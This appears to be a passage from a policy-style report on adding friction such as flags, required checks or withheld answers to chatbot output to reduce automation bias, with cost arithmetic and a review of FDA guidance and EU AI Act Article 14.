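Adaptive friction is a compromise that requires extra work for only some claims. By the break-even rule, it can be worthwhile even when requiring the work for every claim is not. With the original values, requiring the step for every claim loses about $0.30 per claim if 2% are false. Suppose instead that a marker flags 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones, and users must complete the step only for flagged claims. About 14% of the flagged claims are false, so the step gains about $0.63 per flagged claim, or $0.07 per claim overall.

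This works only if the system can tell which claims are doubtful. If the marker flags just 20% of the false claims, the step loses about $0.15 each time. According to *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a model can be confidently wrong. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of 50 works, reports that language models rarely express doubt unless asked and that their stated confidence is much too high. Only ten of the works tried to model the user's uncertainty, mostly from rough measures such as personality traits or self-reports.

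*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) proposes a mild safeguard that puts a yellow flag beside uncertain predictions but keeps them visible. Users can still decide whether to rely on a prediction, and wrongly flagging one does less harm than wrongly blocking it. But the approach depends on accurate uncertainty estimates, and a flag is easier to ignore than a compulsory step.

Interfaces can also add friction where the user probably knows more than the AI. Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, gave 100 people a short quiz on four subjects, such as mathematics and biology. Participants then answered 60 questions with optional AI help. In one group, people who had outscored the AI on a subject had to click a second button to see its answers on that subject. The button came with a reminder of both scores.

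People in this group asked for fewer AI answers even in biology, where nobody had done well enough to face the second button. They may have concluded from the reminders that the AI was worse in general. The quiz also had only five questions per subject, so the system could easily misjudge a user's ability. Someone who knows 60% of a subject would have about a one in three chance of scoring two or less.

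Designers could base friction on the stakes instead, for example by adding it to questions about drug doses but not films. The subject of a question is easier to detect than an error in the answer. But a chatbot often cannot detect how someone will use the information. A question about the maximum dose of paracetamol could come from a worried parent or a novelist.

### Letting users decide

One argument for letting users turn on friction themselves is that they know better than the chatbot what is at stake. Someone could ask for a source check on financial questions but not on recipes. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026) similarly proposes that nudges, or gentle prompts, in patient chatbots should be optional, transparent and in line with what the user wants. One of its examples is "You set a goal of walking daily, want to go now?"

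The people who most need an optional safeguard may never turn it on. The participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment who never opened an ordinary web page would probably not have asked for a compulsory check. A company could reach more of them by switching the safeguard on by default. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites a precedent from American retirement plans, where automatic enrolment raised participation among new employees from 49% to 86%. But more people would switch off a source check, because it interrupts them repeatedly, while they barely notice an automatic pension contribution.

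Another objection to compulsory steps is that they are paternalistic, meaning that they restrict people's choices for their own good. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* defines a nudge as something that shifts behaviour without removing options or changing incentives. A verification prompt fits this definition, but a source gate does not, because it removes the option of reading the answer straight away. Collins and colleagues would rather add a click than hide an AI's answer, because hiding it "could impair user freedoms". *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) objects even to AI that nudges people towards predetermined choices, and favours systems that ask open questions so that people still form their own judgements.

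No interface is neutral. A fluent answer with its sources hidden behind a button influences people, mostly towards acceptance. Defenders of compulsory checking can cite this, but it supports a better default rather than removing the choice. In 2003, the economist Colin Camerer and colleagues proposed a test called asymmetric paternalism, under which a rule is easier to justify if it greatly helps people who make mistakes and places little burden on everyone else. Requiring a check on every answer does badly on this test, because careful users must complete it each time and gain almost nothing.

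The objection that required checking is paternalistic is much weaker when a mistake would harm other people. Lijo imagines two analysts who each use AI to write a brief with figures from company filings. The first checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second likes the draft and finishes in six, leaving the errors for whoever uses the brief. An employer who requires both analysts to check their figures is protecting clients and colleagues, not the analysts themselves. The same reasoning applies to a lawyer who files a document in court, but not to someone who asks a chatbot a question out of curiosity.

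### Improving or withholding the answer

A company could also reduce errors before the user sees them. Improving the model helps people who never check, and it takes none of their time. If the remaining errors are too hard to remove, the system can decline to answer or leave out the doubtful parts. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a result that a system that answers consistently however a problem is phrased cannot avoid errors unless it can abstain. In Do and Geyer's experiment, removing or blurring doubtful text worked better than highlighting it, though the experiment used nearly perfect information about which parts were wrong.

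Withholding a claim prevents all the harm it could do if it is false, but also loses all its value if it is true. With the values from the break-even example, and assuming that people would otherwise accept every claim, withholding one beats showing it without friction when the chance that it is false is above

M ÷ (L + M) = 10 ÷ 60, or about 17%

Comparing this with the required step shows roughly when each option works best. If the chance that a claim is false is below about 6%, the chatbot should simply show it. Between about 6% and 18%, it should require a check, and above 18% it should withhold the claim. The exact limits mean little because they are based on invented values, and higher stakes would lower them. But the comparison shows that a compulsory check is most useful for claims that are too doubtful to show unchecked and too likely to be true to withhold.

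To apply such limits, a system would need a reliable estimate of the chance that each claim is false. Adaptive friction also depends on this estimate, but errors do more harm here because users can still pass an unnecessary check, whereas they may never learn of a true claim that the system withheld.

### What current rules ask for

Rules in the United States and the European Union mostly require developers to make checking possible rather than require users to check. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many kinds of medical software as devices, but a 2016 law exempts some tools that give recommendations to clinicians. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance that the FDA finalized in January, explains the conditions for this exemption.

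One condition is that the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. The FDA advises developers to explain in plain language how the software works and what data it uses, and to tell clinicians about missing information. It also recommends showing the information most relevant to the decision first and making more detail available, which is a form of progressive disclosure. The condition does not require clinicians to look at the sources before they see a recommendation.

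The FDA does not apply the exemption to software for urgent decisions, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. According to the guidance, automation bias also increases under time pressure. The concern is reasonable, but it also shows the limits of a mandatory check, since an emergency is the worst time to withhold an answer. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency has still not clarified when a decision counts as time-critical. Software that gives such recommendations to patients does not qualify for the exemption.

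Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, part of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must enable the people who oversee them to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on their output, which the article calls automation bias. These people must also be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard it. For certain biometric identification systems, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. This compulsory check applies to organisations making decisions about other people.

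These duties do not apply yet. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2027 (originally August 2026) for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and August 2028 (originally August 2027) for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

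Awareness may not change much by itself, since people can know that a chatbot makes mistakes and still accept its next answer. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A provider can explain the risk in its instructions, for instance, but the employer decides how many cases a reviewer must review each hour. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about an investment fund falls outside Article 14, so the company still decides whether that person sees a prompt, a source gate or just the answer.
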